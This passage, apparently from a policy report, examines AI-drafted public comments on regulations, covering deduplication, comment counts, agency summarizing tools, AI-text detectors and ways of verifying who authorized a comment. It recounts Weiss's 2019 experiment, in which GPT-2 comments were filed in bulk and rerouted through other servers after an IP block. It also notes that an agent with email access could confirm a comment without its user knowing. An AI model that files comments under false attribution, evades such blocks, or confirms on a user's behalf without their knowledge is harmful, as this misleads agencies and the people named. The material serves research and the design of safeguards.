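The score doesn't measure what the draft left out. If the delegate had forgotten the request for 7:30, Dana might still have endorsed every claim that remained after the deletions. The comment would then have scored 100% without asking for what she wanted. The platform therefore needs a second score, the share of her own points that the draft includes. This score is five out of five for the draft in the table, and would be four out of five, or 80%, without the request.

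One draft gives little evidence of how good the delegate is in general. But if many users doubt the same claim about ambulances, the platform should stop the delegate from adding it rather than rely on each user to catch it.

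## How agencies group, count and weigh comments

When a docket has thousands of comments, agency staff usually group similar ones before reading them closely. Even if Dana's comment says exactly what she thinks, how they group it affects whether anyone notices her point about the 7:45 opening.

### From identical copies to similar meanings

The simplest method is exact matching, in which software groups comments with identical text. It is fast and rarely puts the wrong comments together. But a single added comma separates two copies of a form letter, unless the software ignores punctuation.

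Software can find edited copies of a comment by comparing short sequences of words. For example, "The bridge made me late twice" contains two five-word sequences, "the bridge made me late" and "bridge made me late twice". The overlap between two comments is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two comments.

Suppose a commuters' group has a form letter of 104 words, which contains 100 five-word sequences. Dana changes one word in the middle. That alters the five sequences containing the word, so her version still shares 95 with the original. The two versions have 100 + 100 − 95 = 105 distinct sequences between them, so their overlap is 95/105, or 0.90. Suppose two other members have their delegates make the same complaint in fresh words. Their letters also have 100 sequences each but share only 10, so the overlap is 10/190, or 0.05.

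An agency might group any two comments with an overlap of at least 0.8. The table shows the results for these letters and a few others.

| Pair of letters | Sequences shared | Different sequences in total | Overlap | Grouped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter and a copy with one word changed | 95 | 105 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Form letter and a copy with two words changed, far apart | 90 | 110 | 0.82 | Yes |
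| Form letter and a copy with three words changed, far apart | 85 | 115 | 0.74 | No |
| Form letter and a copy with 50 words added | 100 | 150 | 0.67 | No |
| Two delegates' letters | 10 | 190 | 0.05 | No |

Three small changes are therefore enough to make a short form letter look like a separate comment. But if the form letter had 1,004 words and Dana added 50 about her shift, the overlap would be 1,000/1,050, or 0.95, and the software would file her letter as a copy. Staff could then miss the only part she wrote herself unless the tool highlights the differences.

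Comparing every pair of comments takes a long time, because a million comments make about 500 billion pairs. Spangher and colleagues grouped the comments in DOCKET with a shortcut called MinHash. A formula turns each word sequence in a comment into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the software keeps only the comment's smallest number. It repeats this with other formulas, perhaps 200 in all, so that 200 numbers represent a comment of any length.

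The share of these numbers that two comments have in common estimates their overlap. The two form letters contain 105 different sequences between them, 95 of which are in both. Each sequence is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the letters should match on about 181 of the 200 numbers. The two delegates' letters should match on about 11. To avoid checking every pair, the software can split the numbers into 20 blocks of ten and compare two comments only if at least one whole block matches. The form letters would have a matching block more than 99.9% of the time, and the delegates' letters almost never would.

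MinHash makes the comparison faster, but it still can't match complaints that make the same point in different words. To do that, software has to group texts by meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "The 7:45 opening makes me late for work" and "I miss the start of my shift because the bridge goes up at a quarter to eight" share no five-word sequence, but their embeddings should be close, so an agency could discover that the two delegates' letters make the same point.

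Embeddings can also group comments that should be kept separate. "Move the opening to 7:30" is close to "Move the opening to 7:15", and perhaps to "Don't move the opening to 7:30", because all three share a subject and most of their words. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, had this problem when comparing proposed Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules with the final versions. Their software used embeddings to classify whether the agency had merely reworded a requirement or had changed what people must do. When the software labeled a change "reworded", two human readers agreed only 17% to 20% of the time.

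A second check makes matching more accurate. To match comments with provisions and agency replies, Spangher and colleagues used embeddings only to find likely pairs. Another model then processed both texts of each pair together, which raised a combined score for precision and recall from 0.49 to 0.69. They used GPT-5-mini to make the final decision on the pairs that still looked plausible. They also matched individual claims instead of whole comments. If Dana complains about her shift in four sentences and mentions a jammed crossing gate in the fifth, software that groups whole comments would probably put hers with the complaints about lateness and miss the problem with the gate.

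Deduplication can save agency staff a lot of reading. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, collected 9,438 comments from two federal dockets and set aside 6,923 (73%) as near-duplicates. If AI delegates had written each of those 6,923 comments afresh, matching by shared wording would have saved much less reading, and staff would have had to group comments by meaning, which is less reliable.

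### What the public totals count

Published comments on Regulations.gov rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, but Marcum and Paine found that agencies had not opened more dockets. Instead, single dockets now draw enormous numbers of comments more often. The 62,432 rulemaking dockets in their data hold 19.77 million comments, an average of about 317 each, but many dockets get few or none. The data leave out agencies with their own comment systems, including the Federal Communications Commission.

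The number of comments "received", which reporters usually quote, has been much less reliable. Until September 2026, one person could increase it by as much as 999,999 by answering one question on the comment form. Haddad and Marcum showed this in July with a test for *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). McKenzie (2026) had reported for the American Institute of Physics that the Office of Management and Budget's proposed grants rule had 496,769 comments, which was the number displayed on the site.

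The General Services Administration removed the question from the form on September 4 and relabeled the count six days later, but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad then compared the numbers of comments received and posted on other dockets.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries on the form |
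| Bureau of Land Management notice used for the test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' own entry |
| Safety directive for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, perhaps an inflated entry |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The EPA posts one letter to represent each mass campaign |

The last row shows that a large gap can have an innocent explanation. The EPA had posted 47 such representative letters, which probably stand for most of the missing comments. Some false totals may also be honest mistakes. The Daily Signal reported that the Education Department blamed a "clerical error" in one comment for adding more than 200,000 to a count, though a critic of the department's policy didn't believe that explanation.

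An official can learn little about what people think from a correct total alone. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analyzed about 51,000 of the comments on the grants rule and found that about 94% opposed it and 6% supported it. Form letters made up 16% of all the comments. Only one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, while nearly nine in ten supporting comments came from a single campaign. These figures show both the balance of opinion and how much of it was organized, but they would be harder to produce for a docket full of delegates' comments.

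### Whether numbers should matter

Suppose the Coast Guard groups its comments perfectly and learns that 9,000 people want the 7:45 opening moved. People have long disagreed about whether their request should carry more weight than the same request from nine people.

The number of comments carries no legal weight. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit wrote that rulemaking is not a process in which "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". In 2001 the same court held that the Federal Communications Commission did not have to take the approach most commenters wanted. Stuart Shapiro, a former official at the Office of Management and Budget, told Stat News (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026) that no administration would let the totals affect its decision. Herz (2021) points out in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* that if agencies read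 comments instead of counting them, it is unclear what thousands of near-identical ones add.

In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, Mendelson (2011) agrees with the courts that comments are not votes, but points out that agencies decide many questions that expertise can't settle. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission set standards for infant bath seats, some commenters wanted a ban because they thought the convenience wasn't worth the risk of drowning. Engineers can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it parents should accept. The Commission did not reply to the argument.

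Mendelson gives the example of jet skis at Assateague Island National Seashore, on the coast of Maryland and Virginia. The National Park Service proposed to ban them from most of the park but allow them in two areas. Of the roughly 7,600 comments it received, 7,264 supported a complete ban. The Park Service reported those numbers, discussed safety and crowding, and kept the two areas open without addressing the call for a complete ban.

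She suggests that value-based comments deserve special attention under five conditions: they are numerous, a strong majority of them agree, the law allows the agency to consider the issue, the comments are coherent and persuasive, and they favor a different course from the one the agency had planned. The agency should then investigate further, for instance by commissioning a poll, holding focus groups or convening a randomly chosen citizens' jury.

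In 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was deciding who could have a switch to turn off a car's airbags. Members of the public sent about 600 comments, and nearly all wanted the choice for everyone. The agency thought they misjudged the danger, so it held focus groups and learned that better information would correct many of the misunderstandings. It still restricted the switches, but the comments led it to add a public education campaign.

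On rare occasions an agency has let commenters' preferences decide a question. In 2000 the Agriculture Department decided that irradiated food could not carry the organic label, and said it based this "solely on consumer preference" as shown in the comments. Public opinion was unusually well suited to that question, since a label is supposed to mean what shoppers think it means.

The obvious objection is that commenters choose themselves. Mendelson reports the legal scholar Stuart Benjamin's suggestion that random opinion polls would be a better guide, but replies that polls reach far fewer people, many of whom refuse to answer. Benjamin has the better argument here. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is typically accurate to within about three percentage points if most of them respond, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for 40,000 volunteers without knowing how they differ from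 people who stayed silent. The objection doesn't defeat Mendelson's proposal, though, because she mainly wants large numbers of comments to prompt an agency to find out more, and an unrepresentative group can still alert officials to something they hadn't considered.

Other critics, Cynthia Farina, Mary Newhart and Josiah Heidt, worried about groups' role in organizing comments. In her reply, *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), Mendelson repeated that agencies should either take large volumes of comments more seriously or admit that they won't consider them. Telling people that their preferences will carry no weight may discourage them, but it seems fairer than inviting their "views" and then ignoring them.

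AI delegates make Mendelson's conditions easier to meet, because a group can use them to produce many coherent comments that agree with each other, even if its members care no more than they did before. Mendelson also defended form letters, arguing that people will probably press "send" only if the text reasonably matches their views. But writers in a study by Röttger and colleagues left most AI-written paragraphs unedited, so pressing "send" may be weaker evidence of a person's views than she assumed.

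Local boards have more freedom to respond to the number of comments. A council member who faces reelection next year has a legitimate reason to care how many voters object. More than 20,000 emails may have influenced the Southern California air board's vote in 2025. A study of about 42,500 comments to the San Francisco Planning Commission, summarized by the pro-housing group California YIMBY, found that projects with more favorable comments were more likely to win approval. This doesn't prove that the comments affected the decisions, because a good project may please both neighbors and commissioners.

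The number of comments can influence federal agencies by a similar route. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* examines whether pressure campaigns influence officials directly or through the elected politicians who oversee them. A member of Congress from Palm Beach sees 9,000 letters as coming from 9,000 constituents, even though Coast Guard staff may reduce them to one line in a spreadsheet.

### What agencies have done with the comments

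Research on the EPA suggests that the volume of comments has little direct effect. The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 of the agency's rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. In its replies, the EPA referred to campaigns less often than to other comments. Its final rules generally didn't make the changes commenters requested, especially those requested by campaigns. Balla and colleagues concluded that legal duties mattered more to the agency than political pressure, since campaign letters usually contain little of the "relevant matter" that the law requires agencies to consider.

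Another explanation is that campaigns ask for larger changes. Many want an agency to abandon a rule or greatly strengthen it, and courts may require a new comment period if the final rule departs too far from the proposal. An agency can more easily grant a trade association's request to change a deadline.

Fan and Yao studied the EPA in finer detail, using 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. They split the proposed rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a reporting deadline or an emissions limit, and had a language model identify which comments addressed each one. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

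Much of the difference may come from comparing different rulemakings, so it may not show that the number of comments matters. A controversial rule attracts more comments and may also change more for other reasons, such as White House review or the threat of a lawsuit. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The true effect could be substantial or zero.

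Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one commenter supported, a gap that could easily be chance. An agency that followed the majority would presumably revise what people opposed and keep what they supported. The comparison is rough, since some obligations had both supporters and opponents and a revision can go in either direction, but it gives no sign that the EPA followed the majority. Treating each group of near-identical form letters as one comment did not weaken the link between attention and revision.

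Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. The software matched at least one comment to only 684 of the 12,243 obligations (5.6%), though it may have missed some. Dana's delegate might therefore help her more by finding the one provision that affects her than by adding another comment to a provision that already has hundreds.

In DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues could link about 18% of all comments to an agency response. When they counted each group of similar comments once, the share ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. The 18% figure is a poor guide to agencies in general, because 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments went to the Federal Communications Commission.

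The earlier figures for shared wording (11% of comments on modified provisions and 26% on new ones) also leave out comments whose substance an agency adopted in its own words. Including them raises the shares to about 23% and 58%. The figure for new provisions is probably too high, because the software matched comments to new provisions by their similarity. Still, these results fit the EPA studies fairly well. A comment seems most likely to succeed when it asks for something specific that the agency is willing to change, regardless of how many other people ask for it.

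### Software that reads for the agency

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments. Kim and colleagues describe several of the tools. The Justice Department's Docketscope looks for duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups the rest by topic and picks out arguments the agency must consider. The Interior Department has a Public Comment Analysis Tool, and a national laboratory built PermitAI for the Energy Department to extract points from comments on environmental reviews.

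Outsiders can't test most of these systems, so Kim and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models that agencies can obtain through approved cloud services. They took 182 real comments, removed anything that identified the writer, and added a name and a job, as in "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor." The names suggested different races and genders, and the job was either street vendor or financial analyst. The models wrote more than 106,000 summaries of these comments, including summaries of versions with added spelling mistakes.

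The researchers found a consistent effect only for the commenter's job, with no effect of gender and no consistent effect of race. When the same comment came from a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar to the original, about 0.7 of a school grade lower in reading level, and about 3% more positive in tone. The differences in similarity and reading level held for different names and different instructions to the model.

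These effects are small, and the job titles themselves may account for part of them. A summary that mentions the writer's job will contain either "financial analyst" or "street vendor". "Financial analyst" has three more syllables, which alone would raise the reading level of a 100-word summary by about a third of a grade. It may also be closer in meaning to a comment about the cost of a regulation. The summaries could therefore score differently even if they treated the argument identically. However, exploratory results suggested that the gap was larger for poorly written comments, whose writers are hurt most when a summary loses part of what they said.

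Summaries also stayed closer to comments with clear positions, good organization and precise vocabulary, while added spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. A delegate might therefore help these models represent Dana accurately by putting her points in a sensible order, but only correcting her spelling would do little.

Summarizing many comments at once raises a different problem, because the software has to leave most of the material out. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan compared official summaries of Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy with what 2,861 participants submitted. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, though the statistical strength of that result depended on the embedding model used to measure coverage. The poorly covered submissions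 were mostly criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. A government that wants to promote AI should be especially careful not to leave such views out of its summaries.

*AI Could Shore Up Democracy*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that an official who reads only a condensed version of the comments may miss the personal circumstances that led people to write, and won't notice a knowledgeable person who could advise the agency for years. The essay still accepts that some summarizing is unavoidable, because a passionate letter has no effect if nobody has time to read it.

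In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which concerned a formal hearing on prices at a livestock market, the Supreme Court said that subordinates could sift and analyze the evidence but that the official who decides must consider it. The case did not involve public comments, but by analogy an agency could probably use software to organize a docket as long as responsible people consider what is in it.

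A commenter would have trouble proving that no official had considered her comment, but she could much more easily prove that the agency didn't answer it, because the comment is in the docket and any reply should be in the final rule. The greatest legal danger is therefore probably that software puts a significant objection into a large group of ordinary complaints and nobody notices or answers it. Blaming the software would hardly help the agency, since the agency has the duty to respond.

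Reading a random sample from each group is good enough for estimating what most people in the group want, but it can miss rare arguments. If staff read 300 comments from a group of 10,000 and find that all of them make the same point, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the group says something else. That could still leave 100 comments, any of which might contain an objection that gets the rule overturned. To find rare arguments, the agency needs software that searches every comment for claims that differ from the rest of the group's. It should test that software by adding known objections to a practice docket and checking whether the software finds them.

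FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for agencies, checks data security and reliability but not whether a model's summaries are fair or accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that agencies also test for fairness when they buy these models, because the size of the occupation effect varied by provider.

### One argument or 10,000 opinions

Suppose the commuters' group gives 10,000 members a delegate that writes a different comment for each, and another 300 people write to the Coast Guard on their own. Exact matching and word overlap would find almost no duplicates. If staff then group the claims by meaning, they might get results like these.

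| Claim | Comments through the group's tool | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| The 7:45 opening makes people late | 9,800 | 190 |
| The opening should move to 7:30 | 9,500 | 120 |
| Bridge openings delay ambulances | 6,200 | 4 |
| An opening at 7:30 would hold up a school bus | 1 | 2 |

Considered as information, the 9,990 complaints about lateness make a single argument and need a single reply. Rewording the argument doesn't add to it, although individual comments may contain useful details about where people work and how long they wait. The point about the school bus also needs a reply because, although only three people mentioned it, it is a reason not to do what 9,620 others asked for.

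Counting claims can mislead an agency about public opinion, as the ambulance example shows. If 6,200 people used the tool to make a point that only four others thought of, the tool probably suggested it. Some of the 6,200 may sincerely agree, but the number reflects the software's influence more than how many commuters were worried about ambulances before they opened it.

As opinion, the comments could represent as many as 10,000 people who want a different schedule. That would be useful to know, even though they belong to one group and don't represent everyone who uses the bridge. The Coast Guard shouldn't reduce them to one opinion merely because their arguments are similar, just as it shouldn't count a petition with 10,000 signatures as one person. But it can count them as 10,000 opinions only if the people named agreed to the comments and the comments reflect their views. If the members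 merely told their delegates to look after their interests, all 10,000 comments might repeat a single model's guess about what commuters want.

So the docket should keep two separate lists. The first would contain each distinct claim, the comments that make it and the agency's reply. The second would count people by the position they took, and show how many used the same group's tool and what each of them had agreed to. The Coast Guard would answer each claim in the first list and use the second to judge whether it had misread public feeling badly enough to need a poll or a public meeting. A city council could reasonably give the second list more weight.

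Recording the number of people separately from the number of comments would also remove a reason for groups to flood the docket. A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum's July post had checked every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only in attachments that didn't come from legitimate organizations. The reader warned that if separate comments are the only way to raise the total, groups will tell their supporters to file separately, and officials will have more to sort through. The reader suggested letting only official organizations upload their supporters' comments in bulk, perhaps after giving a tax number.

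The September fix stopped people from inflating the count, but it also removed the question that recorded how many people had joined a joint comment. Regulations.gov could restore that number as a separate figure, labeled as the organization's own claim and excluded from the total. The commuters' group could then file one comment with its members' names and positions, attach any personal accounts that differ, and still have the docket show that 10,000 people joined.

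## Checking who wrote a comment and who authorized it

Anthony Clewis never agreed to the email that a campaign sent to Bay Area air officials in his name. If the air district had shown him the text and asked whether it was his, he would have said no, whether a person or a machine had written it. Confirmation deals directly with the wrong Clewis complained about, so there is a strong case for accepting an AI-drafted comment once a real person has confirmed it.

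Asking the person named on a comment to confirm it is also practical. An agency can only guess from the prose who wrote the comment, but that person knows whether she agreed to it and can answer in seconds. Dana, whose delegate wrote up her complaint about the 7:45 bridge opening, gets the same treatment as a company that signs its lawyer's letter. Luis, who can't type, keeps the help he needs. Confirmation has limits, since people approve drafts that slightly misstate their views, and a click shows little about how much they care.

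Agencies may still want to know how much of a docket was written by software. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reported in July that the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, often AI-generated.

### Asking the commenter

The easiest way to check authorship is to add a box to the comment form for people who used AI. *Adoption of Recommendations* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021) advises agencies to identify any computer-generated comments they rely on, and the box would help them do that. But the answer wouldn't prove whether a commenter used AI, because anyone can tick the box, and a person who uses AI to file thousands of comments under false names won't disclose it.

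The box would therefore mostly affect honest people. If an agency gives less weight to comments that disclose AI use, commenters will soon learn to leave it unchecked. Someone who used AI because of a disability or because English is her second language may decide not to comment at all. The question is also vague, since it could cover anything from correcting punctuation to inventing the commenter's life story. It would be more useful to ask whether software supplied any facts about the commenter's experience and whether she has read the final text.

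The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1159 describes an existing California law against using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Comments on a regulation serve neither purpose, and SB 1159 doesn't require commenters to disclose AI help.

### Marks that record where content came from

SB 1159 lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" that reads provenance marks, which are information inside a file that records which system made or changed the file. The legislature rewrote the requirements for the tool in a companion bill, SB 1000, which became law on the same day.

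According to the wording reproduced by CalMatters (2026), SB 1159 requires each AI provider to offer a tool for checking "image, video, or audio content" from its own system, but not text. A city clerk could use these tools to check a suspicious speaker on video, perhaps trying several companies' tools in turn, but SB 1159 wouldn't help the clerk check a suspicious letter.

Marks can mislead people even where they exist. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author warned that some marks don't survive file compression or deliberate tampering, and that visible labels can lead people to assume anything unlabeled is authentic.

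From 2029 the hidden mark must also show whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. That could protect a resident who addresses a council through a synthetic voice, because the clerk would see a legitimate reason for the voice. But it would also suggest that she has a disability, which she may prefer to keep private.

A developer can build a faint statistical pattern into a model's choice of words. The pattern shows up only in fairly long passages, and rewording weakens it. People who want to avoid the pattern can run their own model that doesn't add it.

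### A thousand machine-written comments in 2019

Three years before ChatGPT was released, a federal website accepted 1,001 comments from a bot on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Weiss describes the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*.

Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states and used it to generate about 179,000 new ones. Weiss read roughly 2,000 of these, kept the half that were coherent and relevant, and had a program file them from an old laptop over four days in October 2019. The website seems to have blocked the laptop's internet address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The generated comments made up 55% of the 1,810 in the docket until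 Weiss withdrew them. Weiss estimated the cost at under $100.

Weiss then asked 108 online workers, all of whom had passed an easier test, to tell a sample of the bot's comments from real ones. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They recognized 31% of the bot's comments and mistook a third of the real ones for the bot's. Nobody who saw a comment the bot had written in the name of an invented physician realized that it came from software. The workers suspected some real comments because they contained typos or capital letters, or because the sender had left "[Insert Comment Here]" at the top of a form letter.

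The test favored GPT-2, because Weiss had discarded its worst output and the judges spent an average of under 14 seconds on each comment. Medicaid staff might have done better. But GPT-2 was far weaker than any model a citizen would use now, so there is little reason to think that officials can spot AI-written comments by eye. Officials who try may mostly suspect people who write badly.

### What detectors catch now

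Detection software does much better than Weiss's judges. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by human writers and 594 by three AI models, each about 500 words long. Half of the AI passages came from a simple request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. For the other half, the model imitated a particular author's style, using five of that author's pieces as examples.

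| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

The results for imitations are more relevant to AI delegates, since a delegate that has read years of Dana's messages may well write like her. The detectors had the most trouble with imitated scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of it, so they might also do worse on technical comments. Epoch AI didn't test text that a person had edited afterwards.

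Many comments are much shorter than 500 words. Chicago Booth, the business school's magazine, describes another study that included short passages and found that all three of these detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. Even on short passages, GPTZero, the weakest of the three, rated a random AI passage as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 96% of the time.

These results are impressive, but the human writing in Epoch AI's test came from well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers. The test doesn't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a comment by a retired bus driver, or by someone writing in her second language, as AI-written.

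### Why a small error rate can still matter

Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 comments in a docket, and a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It will flag 1,800 of the AI comments and 160 of the 8,000 that people wrote, so about one flag in twelve will be wrong.

That proportion depends heavily on how many of the comments AI wrote. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000, the same detector would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 196, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. An agency doesn't know in advance how many of its comments AI wrote.

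Applying other error rates to the first docket gives very different results.

| Who or what judges | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |
| Pangram, if all the AI text imitates a style | 1,798 | 0 | 0% |
| Originality.ai, on the same assumption | 1,643 | 307 | 16% |
| People as accurate as Weiss's judges | 622 | 2,667 | 81% |

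Pangram made no mistakes on 495 passages, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 48 people in this docket.

Even a correct flag doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Suppose people had read and approved 1,900 of the 2,000 AI-written comments and the other 100 were unauthorized. Of the 1,800 correct flags, about 1,710 would be on comments from people like Dana, and about 90 would be on the unauthorized comments that worry the agency.

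A flagged commenter would find it hard to defend herself. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called the system a black box because nobody can trace how it produced a result. An agency that rejected Dana's comment on this basis couldn't explain to her why it was flagged.

Detectors are more useful for estimating the share of a docket's comments that AI wrote, which doesn't require accusing anyone. The estimate is (*f* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*), where *f* is the share of all comments flagged, *w* is the share of human text wrongly flagged and *c* is the share of AI text caught. In the example, the detector flags 1,960 of 10,000 comments, so the estimate is (0.196 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 20%. In practice the estimate will be rougher, because the detector's error rates on a real docket may differ from its error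 rates in a test.

### ZIP codes and CAPTCHAs

Agencies can start checking authorization by asking for a little information. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at Berkeley, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code or a fact that shows the person's stake in the issue. A city that is planning bike lanes might ask whether someone cycles regularly. The planner Kelly Hickler also favors ZIP codes, because people who fear a data leak may not comment if the agency asks for much more.

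A ZIP code helps agencies separate local opinion from the rest, but it is almost no evidence that the person consented to the comment. The companies that supplied names for the net neutrality campaign had collected people's contact details, so they could have given a ZIP code for everyone on their lists.

A CAPTCHA, such as the reCAPTCHA test on Regulations.gov, is meant to keep software out. When GSA announced the redesigned site, it said that the test "only permits 'real people'". At best, the test shows that a person was at the keyboard, but it doesn't verify that they gave their own name.

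A working CAPTCHA would stop Dana's delegate from filing the one comment she had approved, but it would not stop a worker from pasting in prepared comments, each under a different stranger's name. At one comment a minute, the worker would file 480 in an eight-hour day. Ten such workers would file 20,000 in just over four days and, at $15 an hour, would cost about $5,000.

A CAPTCHA makes fully automatic floods of comments harder, and Weiss recommended that agencies adopt it quickly for that reason. Staff can also spot an attack from a burst of failed attempts. But Weiss acknowledged that bot makers keep finding ways around these tests, and that the tests cause trouble for inexperienced users and people with certain disabilities. Luis is worst off, because the site blocks his agent and he can't easily fill in the form himself.

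### Email confirmation and identity documents

Weiss also discussed having the website send a private code to the commenter's email address or phone. Entering the code proves that whoever filed the comment can read messages sent there. A forger could set up thousands of addresses, but the addresses would leave a trail for investigators.

Email confirmation suits AI delegates much better than a CAPTCHA. After the delegate files Dana's comment, the agency could email her the full text with links to confirm or reject it. Sending these emails would cost very little, though staff would have to help people whose email went to a spam folder. The agency should also accept confirmations for a few days after the deadline, so that people whose delegates file on the last evening don't lose their comments.

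However, a standing agent that can read Dana's email can also click the confirmation link, so the agency could get its confirmation without Dana knowing about the comment. Sending a code to a separate device would help, but only if Dana has kept that device out of the agent's reach.

Identity documents are the best evidence that a commenter is who she says she is. Requiring them would have stopped most of the forgeries in the fake-comment cases, though the FBI warned in December 2024 that generative AI makes counterfeit documents easier to produce. But an identity document doesn't prove that Dana agrees with every sentence her delegate wrote.

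Requiring identity documents is a heavy burden for a comment that may be one paragraph long. An agency would have to check the documents and protect them, or pay a company to do it. Some people have no current identification, and others would be afraid to show it, such as immigrants commenting on an immigration rule or employees criticizing their employers. Courts might also reject the requirement.

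The table shows how the four checks would treat three comments.

| Check | Dana approves her delegate's text and it files for her | A paid worker types in a stranger's name | A bot files under an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| CAPTCHA | Fails | Passes | Fails, unless the bot can solve it |
| Email confirmation | Passes when she replies | Passes if the worker supplied the address | Passes if the bot controls the address |
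| Identity document | Passes if she shows hers | Fails without the stranger's document | Fails without a good forgery |

### Keeping room for people who can't or won't identify themselves

Federal agencies don't always need a commenter's name. GSA's technical instructions for Regulations.gov list "anonymous" as one of three kinds of commenter, along with individuals and organizations. Requiring Dana to prove her identity would make little sense when she could submit the same comment anonymously.

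An agency could therefore match the check to what the commenter wants. It could read an anonymous comment for its facts and arguments without checking who wrote or authorized it. If Dana wants the agency to count her as a supporter of a change, she could confirm her comment by email. If she claims firsthand experience that might affect the decision, staff could contact her about it. Weiss mentions a similar arrangement, in which a site accepts unverified comments but labels them.

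An agency can confirm a comment without making the commenter's personal details public. According to GSA's instructions, the public can never see a commenter's email address, phone number or street address on Regulations.gov. Each agency decides whether to show names, cities and ZIP codes. Afzalan would let people stay anonymous to the public after an agency has validated them, hoping this would make them more candid.

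Any online check excludes people without reliable internet access or an email account. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends verifying human activity "where feasible", with special attention to accessibility and privacy. It also recommends more public hearings and more surveys of people who have used a government service. Agencies could keep accepting paper letters without a check, since printing and postage make sending large numbers of them expensive.

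### Checking after the comment arrives

An agency can also accept comments without checking them first and look for falsely attributed ones later, which shifts most of the work from commenters to its staff. Under ACUS's 2021 advice, people could disown a comment falsely attributed to them, and agencies could notify the person named on a comment they had flagged.

Notifying everyone would be more useful, because few people search dockets for their own names. But the agency normally has only the contact details that came with the comment. If a forger gave his own email address for Clewis's comment, the notice would go to the forger. Silence would also be hard to interpret, since it may mean that the person agreed, missed the message or never existed.

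A right to disown comments could also lead some people to deny comments they did send. For example, a commenter whose employer has found her comment may say she never sent it. The agency loses little by believing her, since it can still use her argument.

A sample audit burdens even fewer people. Staff choose comments at random and keep trying to reach the people named on them until most have answered, unlike in the Southern California air district's check, where most didn't answer. If 200 people answer and ten deny sending a comment, an estimated 5% of the comments are false, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. At 20 minutes a person, including repeated calls, this takes about 67 hours of staff time whether the docket has 10,000 comments or a million.

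The audit doesn't identify the other false comments, so it works best when the agency knows which company filed each comment. If 40 of 100 people contacted from one company's batch deny their comments, staff can investigate the whole batch and leave everyone else alone.

### Personhood credentials

An identity document gives an agency much more information than it needs. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person.

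The issuer might be a government office or another trusted institution. It checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, perhaps by looking at her passport or meeting her. It then issues a credential that she keeps on her phone. When she uses it on a website, cryptography lets her prove that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. The site sees a code that stays the same each time she returns but differs from the code any other site sees. Neither the issuer nor the sites should be able to connect her activity, even if they share records.

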